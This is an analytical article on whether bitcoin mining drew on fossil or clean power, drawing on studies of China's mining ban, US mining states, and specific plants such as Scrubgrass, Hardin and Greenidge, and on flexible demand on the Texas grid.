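The result for wind and solar is weaker evidence than the result for coal. The margin of error on wind runs from a fall of about 400 GWh to a rise of about 250 GWh, so wind could have supplied a third of the miners' electricity without a clear effect in the data. No change would also be expected because existing wind farms keep running when customers leave, unless the power lines are full. Banning miners can shut down coal plants within weeks, but it doesn't remove wind farms that mining may have helped pay for.

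### Where the machines went

Mining equipment fits in shipping containers, and many miners sent it abroad. George and colleagues compared Chinese exports of mining machines with exports of similar electronics, both to mining countries and to other countries. After the ban, exports of mining equipment to the United States rose by about $34 million a month more than this comparison would predict. American mining states imported more of the equipment than other states, and the computing power of US miners more than doubled.

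The arrival of the machines lets the same method run in the opposite direction. George and colleagues compared five states that they classify as mining hubs with the other 43 contiguous states. Again in GWh a month:

| | Consumption | Fossil generation | Non-fossil generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | +795 | +719 | +661 |
| California | +759 | +328 | +99 |
| New York | +234 | +368 | −922 |
| Georgia | +172 | +179 | −78 |
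| Kentucky | +121 | +462 | −106 |
| Average of the five | +416 | +411 | −69 |

On average, fossil generation rose 99 percent as much as consumption, but the state results behind that average don't fit together well. California's consumption rose almost as much as that of Texas, although George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines in California and suspect that some of its apparent miners were only routing their internet traffic through the state. Business use in California rose by 1,120 GWh and household use fell by 371 GWh, as one would expect when people return to offices after a pandemic. Controlling for the strictness of lockdowns did not change the five-state average, but that control may not fully capture the return to offices. With California moved to the comparison group, average consumption rose by 313 GWh and fossil generation by 425 GWh.

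In New York, the last reactor at the Indian Point nuclear plant closed on 30 April 2021, one day before the period that counts as "after the ban". That closure probably explains most of the fall in non-fossil generation, and gas plants would have had to replace the reactor's output whether or not miners came. George and colleagues report no check that accounts for the closure.

The miners' claim should hold in Texas if it holds anywhere, since the state has the most mining and plenty of wind and sun. Non-fossil generation there rose by 661 GWh a month, almost as much as fossil generation. Solar construction was already accelerating in Texas for other reasons, so this doesn't show that miners caused the increase, but it also doesn't fit the view that only gas and coal plants responded. Total generation rose by 1,380 GWh a month, much more than consumption, even though Texas trades little power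 with its neighbors. At least one of those two estimates must be far off as a measure of what miners did.

For the five states together, the margin of error for the change in non-fossil generation runs from a fall of about 550 GWh to a rise of about 415 GWh, which is as large as the whole rise in consumption. There is reasonably strong evidence that fossil plants ran more, but only weak evidence that clean plants did not.

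George and colleagues then used daily records from 1,250 fossil-fuel plants to compare older and newer plants, in mining states and elsewhere, before and after the ban. The increase came from old coal plants, whose output in mining states rose by about 42 GWh a month, or roughly 10 percent, relative to old coal plants in other states. Newer coal plants and gas plants showed no clear change. By the same comparison, the old coal plants in mining states also ran about 1.2 more hours a day. The paper's headline estimate is 1.8 hours, which also measures them against newer coal plants.

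Part of this gain is a decline that old coal plants in mining states avoided, since those in other states were losing about 30 GWh a month relative to newer plants as their owners wound them down. Reclassifying California doesn't change the coal estimate. But fuel prices are another possible explanation. The price of natural gas more than doubled between early 2021 and mid-2022, which made old coal plants worth running again. The method removes the nationwide part of that effect, but if coal plants in Texas or Kentucky gained more from expensive gas than those elsewhere, their extra output would look like a response to mining.

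### How much of the ban's effect leaked away

George and colleagues estimate that relocation, which economists call leakage, offset about a third of the ban's effect. When they analyzed the two countries together, monthly electricity consumption fell by 1,692 GWh in each of the four Chinese provinces and rose by 419 GWh in each of the five American states, so the total American rise was 31 percent of the total Chinese fall. For fossil generation, the share was 37 percent.

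These figures could be too high or too low. Leaving out California would bring the share for consumption down to about a fifth. But the calculation ends in July 2023 and omits Kazakhstan and Russia, for which monthly consumption data were missing or incomplete, as well as American states outside the five. Bitcoin's rules don't lower the reward when a country bans mining, so over time miners elsewhere would probably replace most of the lost activity, though they would use less electricity if they paid more for it or bought more efficient machines.

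*Does Carbon Pricing Displace Crypto-Mining Emissions?*, a 2026 paper, uses daily emissions data from 2019 to 2025 to look for the missing relocation to Russia. It finds that Russian power-sector emissions follow the bitcoin price more closely when European carbon prices are rising, but only on days when emissions growth is low or typical. This is weak evidence of relocation because miners can't ship machines across a border from one day to the next.

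Sources also disagree about whether the move made bitcoin dirtier. The same paper cites an estimate by de Vries and colleagues that the renewable share of bitcoin's electricity fell from 41.6 to 25.1 percent after the ban, and that emissions rose by about 17 percent. Batcoinz's *Common False Claims about Bitcoin and Energy*, a post on a pro-mining blog, argues that leaving China cut emissions because mining there ran mostly on coal. The seasonal pattern of mining gives both sides some support, since Sichuan and Yunnan hosted 63 percent of China's mining in the wet summer months and 30 percent in the dry winter ones.

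But both sides count the average mix of power near the miners. If coal plants supplied most of the extra demand even in provinces with many dams, mining in China was never as clean as its location suggested, and the move changed less than either side supposes. By George and colleagues' figures, fossil generation in the two countries together fell by 3,554 GWh a month, because the five states gained less mining than China lost.

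Mining can also shift to other coins when one coin stops using it. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining with a system that chooses who updates the record based on the coins they put up as a deposit. Its miners had used graphics processors, general-purpose chips that can also mine other coins. Within days, computing power on several of those coins jumped. George and colleagues estimate that these increases offset about 30 percent of the change. Their estimate is rough because a mining guess takes a different amount of work on each coin, and because it includes Litecoin and Dogecoin, which miners mostly mine with specialized machines. Ethereum Classic, whose method closely resembles Ethereum's old one, accounts for 17 percent by itself.

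Their estimate of the electricity saved is much less believable. They find that US consumption fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GWh per hour. Even the lower figure is about 60 TWh a year, yet they also write that all Ethereum mining worldwide used about as much electricity as Ghana or Paraguay, which is roughly 20 TWh at most. People use less air conditioning as the weather cools in mid-September, and the weather controls may not have removed all of that effect.

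### Thirty-four American mines

George and colleagues infer the effect of mining from statewide totals, while Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *The environmental burden of the United States' bitcoin mining boom*, start from individual mines and work toward the power plants. They studied the 34 largest mines in the United States, which *New York Times* reporters had located through financial disclosures, land records and satellite images. From August 2022 to July 2023 these mines used 32.3 TWh, about 94 percent of what they would have used running constantly at their combined capacity of 3,910 MW.

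To find out which plants responded, Guidi and colleagues used WattTime's estimates for the 66 regions of the continental United States in which an operator balances supply and demand. For each region, WattTime had estimated from past data what fraction of an extra megawatt-hour each plant would supply. Guidi and colleagues multiplied a mine's yearly consumption by each plant's fraction, then by that plant's pollution per megawatt-hour. For example, a hypothetical 100 MW mine that runs 94 percent of the time uses about 823,000 megawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant in its region supplies a tenth of any extra demand and emits 1 ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the mine is responsible for about 82,000 tons a year from that plant.

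By this method, fossil plants supplied 85 percent of the mines' electricity, through 138 coal plants and 497 gas plants. A mine's emissions depend heavily on its location. A mine in Calvert City, Kentucky, used a third as much power as the country's largest, in Rockdale, Texas, but caused more fine-particle pollution from smokestacks (134 tons compared with 99). The Shawnee coal plant, which has weaker pollution controls than similar plants, runs much more to supply the Kentucky mine.

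Fine particles (PM2.5) are small enough to reach deep into the lungs, and long exposure raises the risk of early death. Using a simplified model of the atmosphere, Guidi and colleagues estimate that the mines exposed 46 million Americans to at least 0.01 additional micrograms per cubic meter, and 1.9 million to at least 0.1, about 1 percent of the federal annual limit of 9. The largest increase, 0.96, was in Metropolis, Illinois, where mining accounted for 13 percent of all fine particles. Some of that came from the Shawnee plant, across the river in Kentucky, which generated more power in response to a mine in North Carolina that Illinois has no power to regulate. The other places with the highest exposure were parts of New York City, the area between Houston and Austin, and northeast Texas. Within these areas, poorer and less white neighborhoods were not systematically more exposed.

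The exposure figures are less certain than the electricity figures. Guidi and colleagues used plant emissions from 2018 and weather from 2005, and they acknowledge that their atmospheric model may overestimate particles on the Texas Gulf Coast and in northeast Texas. They did not estimate deaths or illness. They also assumed that each mine's demand was constant, but their results held up when they tested a case in which mines ran only in the cleanest hours.

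### The dispute over marginal emissions

The mining industry objected quickly. In The Block's *Energy experts slam 'deeply flawed' Harvard-led study on Bitcoin mining's environmental impact* (2025), Daniel Batten, a climate investor who advises the mining company MARA, accused Guidi and colleagues of choosing sites that suited their thesis, relying on news reports and using marginal instead of standard emissions accounting. The Digital Assets Research Institute, which studies the environmental effects of cryptocurrency, made similar criticisms. Both had some grounds for suspicion because the *Times* editor behind the original investigation and two WattTime employees were co-authors of the study, and outsiders have to request WattTime's data to inspect them.

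The complaint about selection is weak. The US Energy Information Administration put the capacity of all 137 American mines at 3,000 to 4,000 MW in March 2023, so the 34 in the study represent most of the industry. The complaint about secrecy is fair, but Guidi and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other ways of identifying the responding plants and report that the results were robust. George and colleagues, who used recorded generation rather than a WattTime model, also found that mostly fossil plants responded.

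Marginal emission rates are the right tool for estimating how a new mine changed emissions, and the industry uses them too. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which favors mining, used marginal rates from WattTime and another firm to calculate the emissions that miners avoid by switching off. Grid averages would usually produce lower estimates. Marginal emissions were consistently higher than average emissions in 22 of 29 European electricity markets that the University of Edinburgh Business School (2025) describes.

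One part of the criticism does survive. As the Bitcoin Policy Institute has pointed out in a different dispute, marginal rates of this kind measure only short-term effects. Gagnon and O'Shaughnessy (2024), in *Consequential Analysis of the Greenhouse Gas Emissions Impacts of Actions*, a report that Amazon funded, combine the short and long run in one formula:

emissions rate = w × short-run rate + (1 − w) × long-run rate

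Here w is the share of the user's lifetime that passes before new construction and closures catch up. In their example, the grid takes three years to respond to demand that lasts 20 years, so w is 0.15. They know of no research on what w should be in practice.

The choice makes a large difference in Texas. Guidi and colleagues' figures for the Rockdale mine imply a short-run rate of about 0.54 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. In Bruno and colleagues' model, once the Texas grid has fully adjusted, mining adds 29 million tons for roughly 250 TWh, or 0.115 tons per megawatt-hour. Giving the short-run rate a weight w of 0.15 produces a combined rate of 0.18, a third of the short-run figure. If the mine lasts only five years, w rises to 0.6 and the combined rate to 0.37, though this leaves out any benefit from wind farms that outlive the mine. A 20-year mine also has a rate of 0.37 if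 wind and solar cost as much as Holland and colleagues assume in their standard case.

Most researchers who have compared the approaches prefer the long-run rate for lasting changes in demand. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, found that it estimated the effect on emissions better than either the short-run rate or the grid average. EPRI's *Emissions Impacts of Rooftop Solar* recommends hourly long-run models for data centers as well. WattTime itself acknowledges that the two marginal rates may differ systematically. Guidi and colleagues' estimates are therefore a good guide to pollution in the year they studied, but not to what the same mines will cause over 20 years. But the long-run rate comes from models, and the mining record can help test whether the construction they project happens.

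### Why the fossil shares differ

The two studies contain several estimates of how much of the miners' power came from fossil plants:

| Comparison | Change in fossil generation | Compared with | Fossil share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese provinces | −953 GWh a month | Consumption, −1,170 | 81% |
| Five US states | +411 GWh a month | Consumption, +416 | 99% |
| The same without California | +425 GWh a month | Consumption, +313 | 136% |
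| United States against other countries | +10,998 GWh a month | Generation, +17,203 | 64% |
| 34 US mines | Modeled plant by plant | Consumption, 32.3 TWh a year | 85% |

A share above 100 percent is possible because a state can export power or lose a nuclear plant, but such a share can't describe the supply to miners alone. The state estimates are ratios of two uncertain numbers, and moving one state to the other group changes the result by 37 percentage points.

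The lowest figure, 64 percent, is the most favorable to miners, but it comes from George and colleagues' comparison of total US generation with that of other countries, so it covers far more than mining. The rise of 17,203 GWh a month is 206 TWh a year, more than the highest estimate in the White House range for all bitcoin mining in the world. Most of that rise must have other causes, including the recovery from the pandemic, and the clean power in it may have gone to other customers.

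That leaves a fossil share of 85 percent both for the American mines and for Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, where dams affect the estimate least. The agreement is partly luck, but the two methods use different data and different models. Fossil plants therefore probably met more than four-fifths of the miners' demand in the first two years or so.

### What two years can show

George and colleagues' data stop 27 months after the ban began. A wind farm can wait longer than that for a grid connection. If miners who arrived in Texas in late 2021 had persuaded a developer to start a new wind farm, it would probably not have been running by July 2023. Clean generation did not clearly rise in that period, but that would be expected whether or not the miners' claim is true.

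The two studies also measure generation and pollution, not how much new capacity developers built. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'* comparison of batteries in Texas and California comes closest to measuring new capacity, but it covers storage rather than wind and solar. The *Bulletin* also treats California as a state without significant mining, while George and colleagues count it among the five hubs. If the *Bulletin* is right, the five-state estimates include a large rise in electricity use that miners did not cause.

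Owners can keep an old coal plant open without building anything or waiting in a grid-connection queue, so this part of the long-run response can appear within months. The output of the old coal plants in Texas, Georgia and Kentucky may be an early sign of it. The link to mining is much easier to trace at Scrubgrass, a Pennsylvania plant that faced retirement until it began supplying miners on its own site.

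## Power plants and wind farms that miners attached themselves to

When a mine draws power from a statewide grid, researchers have to infer which plants responded to it. At a handful of American sites, one owner or one contract tied a mine to a single power plant, and the question narrows to whether that plant would have run, or been built, without the miner. At Scrubgrass, for example, the mining machines stand on the same site as the boilers.

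### Scrubgrass and the bitcoin price

The Scrubgrass power plant in western Pennsylvania can produce 86 MW. It burns coal refuse, the low-grade waste that old coal mines left in heaps, and emits about 1.37 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, much more than an ordinary coal plant. Its long-term contract to sell power ran out in 2013, and its output then dropped. Once the plant had mining machines, its owner, Stronghold Digital Mining, could burn refuse to mine bitcoin, sell the power to the grid, or buy grid power for the machines. In 2020, when grid power was cheap, it mostly bought power from the grid.

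Papp, Almond and Zhang (2023), in *Bitcoin and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, used the bitcoin price as a natural experiment. The plant mined less than 0.2 percent of the world's new bitcoin, so it could not move the price, but the price changed what the plant could earn from one day to the next. They took 1,796 days from May 2018 to March 2023 and estimated:

CO2ₜ = β × Bitcoin priceₜ + controls + errorₜ

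Here β is the extra tonnage the plant emits on a day when bitcoin costs a dollar more. The controls include the local price of coal and separate terms for each year, month and day of the week. The local power price and the electricity needed to mine one bitcoin also affect the plant, but they respond to the bitcoin price, so holding them fixed removes part of the effect being measured. Papp and colleagues therefore ran the equation twice, once with each of these two controls, and argue that one version underestimates the effect and the other overestimates it.

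Papp and colleagues found that each $1 increase in the bitcoin price added 16 to 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. Emissions rose 0.33 to 0.40 percent for each 1 percent increase in price. When they compared only days within the same two-week period, during which the difficulty of mining stays constant, emissions rose 0.69 to 0.71 percent. They call these the long-run and short-run elasticities, and suggest that the long-run one is smaller because the owner can buy more efficient machines over time.

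| | Longer run | Short run |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.33 to 0.40 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Only days when the plant ran | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.33 to 0.35 |
| Using coal prices from three months earlier | 0.15 to 0.17 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Quarter of days with the highest power prices | 0.44 to 0.47 | 1.70 to 1.73 |
| Same plant before mining, 2013 to 2017 | −0.02 to 0 | 0 |

Papp and colleagues describe the elasticities as similarly high across their checks, but this overstates how well the longer-run figure holds up, since two reasonable changes cut it by half. The sign and statistical significance remain. The drop in the second row also shows that much of the response came from whether the plant ran at all on a given day, as it produced nothing on about a third of days.

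The last row is a placebo test. Before the machines arrived, the bitcoin price should have had no effect on the plant, and Papp and colleagues found none. This is decent evidence for the longer-run estimate but weak evidence for the short-run one, because bitcoin was then so cheap that the margin of error is about twice the size of the effect they found after the machines arrived. They ran a second placebo on five other Pennsylvania waste-coal plants with no known mining. None emitted more when the bitcoin price rose, and two emitted slightly less. A sixth plant, Northampton, did respond, even more strongly than Scrubgrass (0.42 to 0.57 in the longer run). Papp and colleagues suspect that it was mining in secret, as was rumored in the press. They may well be right, though a skeptic could count Northampton as a failed placebo.

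### Would Scrubgrass have closed?

The equation cannot answer this because it has a separate term for each year. β therefore comes from comparing days within a year, while a decision to keep a plant open lasts for many years. Papp and colleagues instead point out that coal generation elsewhere in Pennsylvania fell steadily while output at Scrubgrass stayed near its 2015 level. They also cite two news reports that described the plant as close to failure, and a 2012 list by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, of 180 American coal plants "ripe for retirement", including Scrubgrass. Of the 137 other plants on the list with emissions data, 87 (64 percent) had since closed.

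Scrubgrass was among the dirtiest and least efficient plants on that list, which suggests its odds of staying open were worse than average. But most plants on the list did not burn refuse in Pennsylvania, where the state pays plants to do so through tax credits and counts refuse as an alternative energy source. Fortune (2021) reported that state subsidies made such fuel so attractive to miners. The five placebo plants are more comparable to Scrubgrass, and three of them have emissions records for every day of the study, with no miner to support them. It seems more likely than not, though not overwhelmingly likely, that Scrubgrass would have closed without a miner.

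The climate damage depends on whether the plant would have closed without mining. If it would have, Papp and colleagues estimate the damage at $3.11 to $6.79 a day for each extra dollar on the bitcoin price, valuing each ton of carbon dioxide at $190, the US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed figure. If it would have stayed open and sold its power to the grid, the range falls to about $1.08 to $2.64, because mining only forced other, cleaner plants to replace that power. With a 64 percent chance of closure and the lowest estimate in each case, the expected damage is 0.64 × $3.11 + 0.36 × $1.08, or $2.38.

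If the plant would otherwise have closed, the price response would also be only a small part of the harm. The plant emitted 1,059 tons a day on average, and the mining deal would be responsible for nearly all of that, minus any emissions avoided elsewhere because of the plant's sales to the grid. The plant emitted 1,703 tons a day from 2013 to 2017, so a company could truthfully say that emissions fell by more than a third after mining began.

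Papp and colleagues conclude that the damage exceeds the value that mining adds. They compare the damage with the one-dollar price rise itself, which is right only for a plant that mines one bitcoin a day. A comparison per megawatt-hour avoids this problem. At 1.37 tons and $190 a ton, each megawatt-hour from Scrubgrass does $260 of damage. Stronghold's figures for early 2023 imply that modern machines earned about 0.0037 bitcoin per megawatt-hour, worth $79 at the study's average price. The conclusion holds easily for that year, since even the $99 of damage from the grid's marginal plants would exceed the revenue. It fails at the peak of late 2021, when the newest machines earned about $600 per megawatt-hour by Bruno and colleagues' figures.

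Stronghold defended its business by pointing out that burning coal refuse clears heaps that pollute streams and sometimes catch fire. That is a real local benefit, but it is irrelevant to whether mining speeds up clean power.

### Hardin, Greenidge and Panther Creek

The evidence on what would have happened without miners is stronger at Hardin, a 115 MW coal plant in Montana that opened in 2006. In November 2017 its owner said it could close within months unless a buyer appeared, after losses going back to 2014, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Marathon Digital Hardin Facility*. The plant ran on 46 days in 2020, according to Milman (2022), *Bitcoin Miners Revived a Dying Coal Plant*. Late that year the mining company Marathon agreed to buy about 37 MW at 2.8 cents a kilowatt-hour, according to Data Center Dynamics. That comes to about $9 million a year if the machines run constantly.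 In the first nine months of 2021 the plant ran on 236 days, an increase that no other customer explains.

In April 2022 Marathon announced that it would move its machines away from coal, having promised to be carbon neutral by the end of the year (CoinDesk, 2022). Yellowstone Public Radio (2022) noted that mining might be the only thing keeping the Hardin plant active. Yet the Montana legislature's *Coal Fire Generation 2023* still counted Hardin among the few small coal plants running with any regularity, and linked it to mining. Inzonex's *Hardin Generating Station*, a directory page that reuses 2026 tracker data, lists the plant as operating. A company can therefore cut its own reported emissions by leaving a coal plant while the plant it revived keeps running.

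Greenidge, on Seneca Lake in upstate New York, is a more mixed case. The plant opened in 1937 and burned coal. It stood idle from 2011 to 2016, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that fought the plant in court. The private equity firm Atlas Holdings bought it in 2014 and converted it to natural gas, with a capacity of about 106 MW. The plant then sold power to the grid at times of peak demand. Mining began around 2020, and the plant went from running occasionally to running around the clock. Without miners, Greenidge would probably still have run, but for far fewer hours.

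New York officials feared that other old plants would follow Greenidge's example, City & State (2023) reported. In 2022 the state refused to renew Greenidge's air permit, and the regulator said the state did not need the plant's electricity. A judge overturned the refusal in November 2024, and a year later the state and Greenidge settled on a new five-year permit, according to The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Renews Air Permit for New York Bitcoin Mine* (2025).

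By then mining was failing as a business. The owner now calls itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and wants to host AI computing. It had asked for 200 MW from the grid, about twice what its own plant can generate (Misdary, 2026, *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*). In July 2026 New York paused permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, and by November Vulcan was exploring a 14 MW site, according to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026).

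Panther Creek, Stronghold's other waste-coal plant, has a capacity of 80 MW and is the least documented. It was on the same 2012 list as Scrubgrass and burns even more fuel per unit of electricity, but it has no carbon data, so nobody has been able to repeat the study there. It was still burning waste coal in 2024, when it emitted 378 short tons of sulfur dioxide, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Panther Creek Energy Facility*.

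The Canadian miner Bitfarms took over both Pennsylvania plants in 2025. Its chief executive, Ben Gagnon, had already decided that the company's real asset was its access to power (Tully 2026, *Meet "Captain Keel," the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*). The company renamed itself Keel Infrastructure in April 2026, and its August *Form 8-K* (2026) reported that it had taken apart all its American mines to make room for AI data centers. It hopes to start work next to the Panther Creek plant in 2027. It also wants to build a gigawatt-scale data center at Scrubgrass, on what McCormick (2026), in *Developers propose data center in Scrubgrass Township, Venango County*, calls the former site of the power plant.

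If Scrubgrass did shut soon after its miners left, that fits the view that mining kept it open, but doesn't prove it, because Keel had a more profitable use for the land and the grid connection. Either way, the plant ran for several extra years, and its site then passed to AI developers, as the Abilene campus did.

### Wind farms, a reactor and a dam

The industry's own examples look very different. The best known is Soluna, a company that builds computing sites beside wind and solar farms. Its Dorothy site in the Texas Panhandle sits next to a 150 MW wind farm whose output the region's power lines cannot always carry. This is the arrangement Square described in 2021, except that the wind farm had already been running for about eight years.

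| Power plant | Running since | Mine | Mining from | New clean capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Mountain wind farm, Texas, 278 MW | 2001 | 280 MW, used by Marathon | 2022 | None |
| Briscoe wind farm, Texas, 150 MW | 2015 | Soluna's Dorothy, 100 MW | 2023 | None |
| Las Majadas wind farm, Texas, 273 MW | 2020 | Soluna's Kati, 166 MW planned | Construction from 2025 | None |
| Wind farm in Hansford County, Texas, 114 MW | Before the miner bought it | MARA (formerly Marathon) | 2025 | None |
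| Susquehanna nuclear plant, Pennsylvania, 2,500 MW | 1983 | Nautilus, 200 MW | 2023 | None |
| Mechanicville hydroelectric plant, New York | 1897 | A small mine | About 2021 | None |
| Solar array in west Texas, 3.8 MW | New | Block and Blockstream | Announced 2022 | 3.8 MW |

Six of the seven plants existed before the miners arrived. For the seventh, Blockstream, a bitcoin company, and Block, which made the 2021 forecast under its earlier name, Square, jointly announced an array of Tesla solar panels with batteries to run a mine. This is a clear case of miners paying for clean power, but the project is about one-seventieth the size of the King Mountain wind farm.

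Miners' payments to an existing farm could still encourage new wind power. When the power line serving a wind farm is full, the farm earns nothing for the power it can't deliver, and in its first ten years it may also lose a federal tax credit on every megawatt-hour it fails to sell. A miner on site can buy that power, which gives the farm income and preserves any credit. The owner might spend the extra income on newer turbines or another farm, and developers elsewhere might notice that windy, remote sites had become worth more. MARA's purchase of the Hansford County farm could also encourage developers by showing that they can resell a farm at a good price. These effects are plausible, but the companies have not documented a farm that went ahead because of them, though they would have every reason to do so.

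A mine beside a wind farm does not run only on wind. If the Briscoe farm averages 40 percent of its capacity, it produces about 60 MW on average, and a 100 MW mine running all day would need at least 40 MW more from the Texas grid. In calm weather the mine would need all 100 MW from the grid. Soluna switches off at times, which reduces the amount of grid power it needs.

Miners at the Susquehanna nuclear station took electricity that had been going to homes and businesses, so other plants had to replace it. Hardly anyone argues that a 200 MW mine kept the 2,500 MW station open. The station's owner later bought out its mining partner, TeraWulf, and sold the neighboring data center campus to Amazon.

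The mechanism works best where a plant has no other customers. Gridless, a Kenyan company that Block invested in, puts small mines at village hydroelectric plants in Africa, which often produce more than local households can afford to use. A miner's steady payments might decide whether such a plant covers its costs. But these plants are usually under a megawatt, and the same may not hold on a grid with plenty of customers.

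### Mining before the power line arrives

Square's proposal was about farms waiting for a grid connection. Lal, Zhu and You (2023) modeled such farms in *From Mining to Mitigation*, the study behind the Anthropocene article on early-stage projects. They calculated what each wind and solar project planned across the United States could earn by mining in its pre-commercial phase, when the farm generates electricity but does not yet feed the grid. Projects in several states would make a profit. Texas had the most potential, with 32 planned projects that could earn a total of $47 million.

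That averages about $1.5 million a project. A 100 MW solar farm costs around $88 million at the prices Holland and colleagues use, so the mining income would cover less than 2 percent of the cost. That could be enough to make a project profitable if it is already close to breaking even, but most projects are not that close.

In the model, the farm is producing before the miner earns anything, so somebody has already paid for it. Mining income can speed up construction only if lenders count on it in advance, and lenders tend to distrust income that depends on the bitcoin price. The longest wait usually comes earlier, while engineers study the connection and before anyone has ordered a turbine. To mine during that wait, a developer would have to build the entire farm without knowing when, or whether, it could connect. Lal and colleagues show that mining can be profitable in the last few months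 before connection, but not that it gets a farm built.

At Dorothy, the wind farm already had its grid connection, but the mine had to wait. Soluna's finished buildings stood idle until the Texas grid operator approved the mine in 2023.

### Scoring the 2021 forecast

Square's conditional forecast was 40 GW of new mining. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that all US mines used 0.6 to 2.3 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, an average of roughly 3 to 10 GW from all power sources. The agency also calculated that 101 of the 137 mines it had identified could draw at most about 10.3 GW in total, which is about a quarter of Square's forecast.

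The newer *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, estimated that bitcoin mining used 138 TWh a year worldwide, an average of 15.8 GW. That is in the middle of the 10 to 20 GW range that Square started from in 2021. Three-quarters of the mining in the Cambridge survey took place in the United States, but American firms were overrepresented, and an older estimate by the same center put the share at 38 percent. These shares imply that American mining used roughly 6 to 12 GW.

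The forecast was even less accurate about location. Square expected the new machines to be placed beside delayed wind and solar projects, but except at one small array, the mines in the table joined plants that were already connected to the grid. Many delayed projects did get built. Solar capacity in Texas grew from roughly 5 GW at the end of 2020 to more than 25 GW four years later, but little of that had a miner attached.

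Falling profits did some of the damage, and Square could not have known the bitcoin price in advance. But margins would have been tight anyway, because more machines would share the same reward. At the $40 million a day that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cites, adding 40 GW of mining to 15 GW would bring in about $30 per megawatt-hour if all the machines ran around the clock. Square put the price of wind and solar power at $20 to $50 per megawatt-hour, so almost nothing would have been left to pay for the machines unless the bitcoin price rose several times over.

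### Why lists of cases cannot give an average

Critics of mining can correctly cite Hardin, Scrubgrass and Greenidge, and its defenders can correctly cite Dorothy, King Mountain and Susquehanna, but most American mining happens elsewhere. The four fossil plants have a combined capacity of about 390 MW, and the mines at the Briscoe and King Mountain wind farms total 380 MW, while American mining as a whole totals 3 to 10 GW.

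Whether a mine gets listed also depends on how it comes to public attention. Large fossil plants report their emissions to the federal government, so a reporter can see a declining plant start running more. A mine at a wind farm becomes known because its owner puts out a press release. A mine that signs an ordinary contract with a utility is of little interest to either side, although it also affects which plants run. Suppose that out of 100 mines of equal size, ten revive coal plants, ten pay for new solar farms and eighty draw on the grid. Each side could cite ten true stories, but those stories wouldn't show what effect the other eighty mines had.

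Adding up megawatts across the lists adds to the problem, because miners affected output differently at existing wind farms and revived coal plants. Without miners, the King Mountain wind farm would have generated nearly as much electricity, while the Hardin coal plant would have generated very little. For the plants listed, there is reasonable evidence that miners kept some coal generation going and almost none that they added clean capacity on a comparable scale. These cases are weak evidence about the average mine, which affects generation through electricity prices, so its effect doesn't appear in any single plant's records.

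Calculating an average would require a full list of mines, with each one's size and power source. The Energy Information Administration tried to compile one in early 2024 by ordering mining companies to report their electricity use. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

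## Flexible demand in mining and in AI computing

The US government never completed its list of mines, but the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, has electricity readings for the large ones. Those readings show whether miners switch off when power runs short, and much of the environmental case for mining depends on whether they do. In their model of Texas, Bruno and colleagues found that emissions rose by about 60 percent if miners never stopped, but by only 5 percent if they always cut their use to make up for a shortfall in wind and solar power. AI developers now also promise to make their electricity use flexible.

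### Four reasons for a Texas miner to stop

The simplest reason miners shut down is the price of power. Wholesale prices in Texas change every few minutes and can reach $5,000 a megawatt-hour. *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (Menati, Lee and Xie, 2022) gives an example in which mining one bitcoin takes 143 megawatt-hours and the coin sells for $25,000, so each megawatt-hour earns about $175. When power costs more than that, the miner loses money by running.

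Many large miners buy power years ahead at a fixed price, often around $30 per megawatt-hour, and can sell it back to the market. If the market price reaches $1,000, a miner who paid $30 makes $970 by reselling the power, compared with $145 by mining. The contract affects who profits from the high price, but the miner should stop mining when the market price reaches $175, with or without a contract.

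Texas also charges large users for power lines based on how much they consume when demand on the grid is highest. ERCOT finds the quarter-hour of highest demand in each month from June to September and divides the cost of the lines among users in proportion to their consumption in those four intervals. Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, calculate that a 500 MW mine running through all four would owe $29.8 million a year. Nobody knows in advance which afternoons will set the peaks, so miners stop on every afternoon that might. If the 500 MW mine avoids the charge by stopping for 100 hours a year, it saves about $595 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't use, more than three times what mining would have earned in the $175 example.

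Finally, ERCOT's responsive reserve program pays users to be ready to cut their demand, either automatically or within ten minutes of a request. Menati, Lee and Xie put the average payment at $11.27 for each megawatt held ready for an hour. If p is this payment, d the fraction of the time that ERCOT calls on the miner, and r the mining profit lost on each megawatt-hour cut, the miner gains p − d × r per megawatt each hour. With r at $145, the miner gains unless ERCOT calls on it more than about 8 percent of the time, and ERCOT does so far less often than that.

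| Reason to stop | Gain for a 100 MW mine | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| High market price | Avoids buying power at a loss | Nobody else |
| Resale of contracted power | Market price minus contract price | Buyers at the peak, or the supplier that promised cheap power |
| Peak-hour charge for power lines | Up to $6.0 million a year | Other users of the lines |
| Responsive reserve | Up to $9.9 million a year | All customers, through their suppliers |
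| Emergency response, a last-resort reserve | Up to $5.3 million a year | All customers, through their suppliers |

A mine cannot collect all of these payments, because it can't sell the same megawatt as two kinds of reserve. But the total can exceed what it earns from mining. In August 2023, during a long heat wave, Riot Platforms, which owns the Rockdale mine, reported $31.7 million in power credits. About $24 million came from contracted power it didn't use and $7 million from demand response. It mined 333 bitcoin that month, worth roughly $9 million. Riot at times cut its demand by 95 percent, according to *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025).

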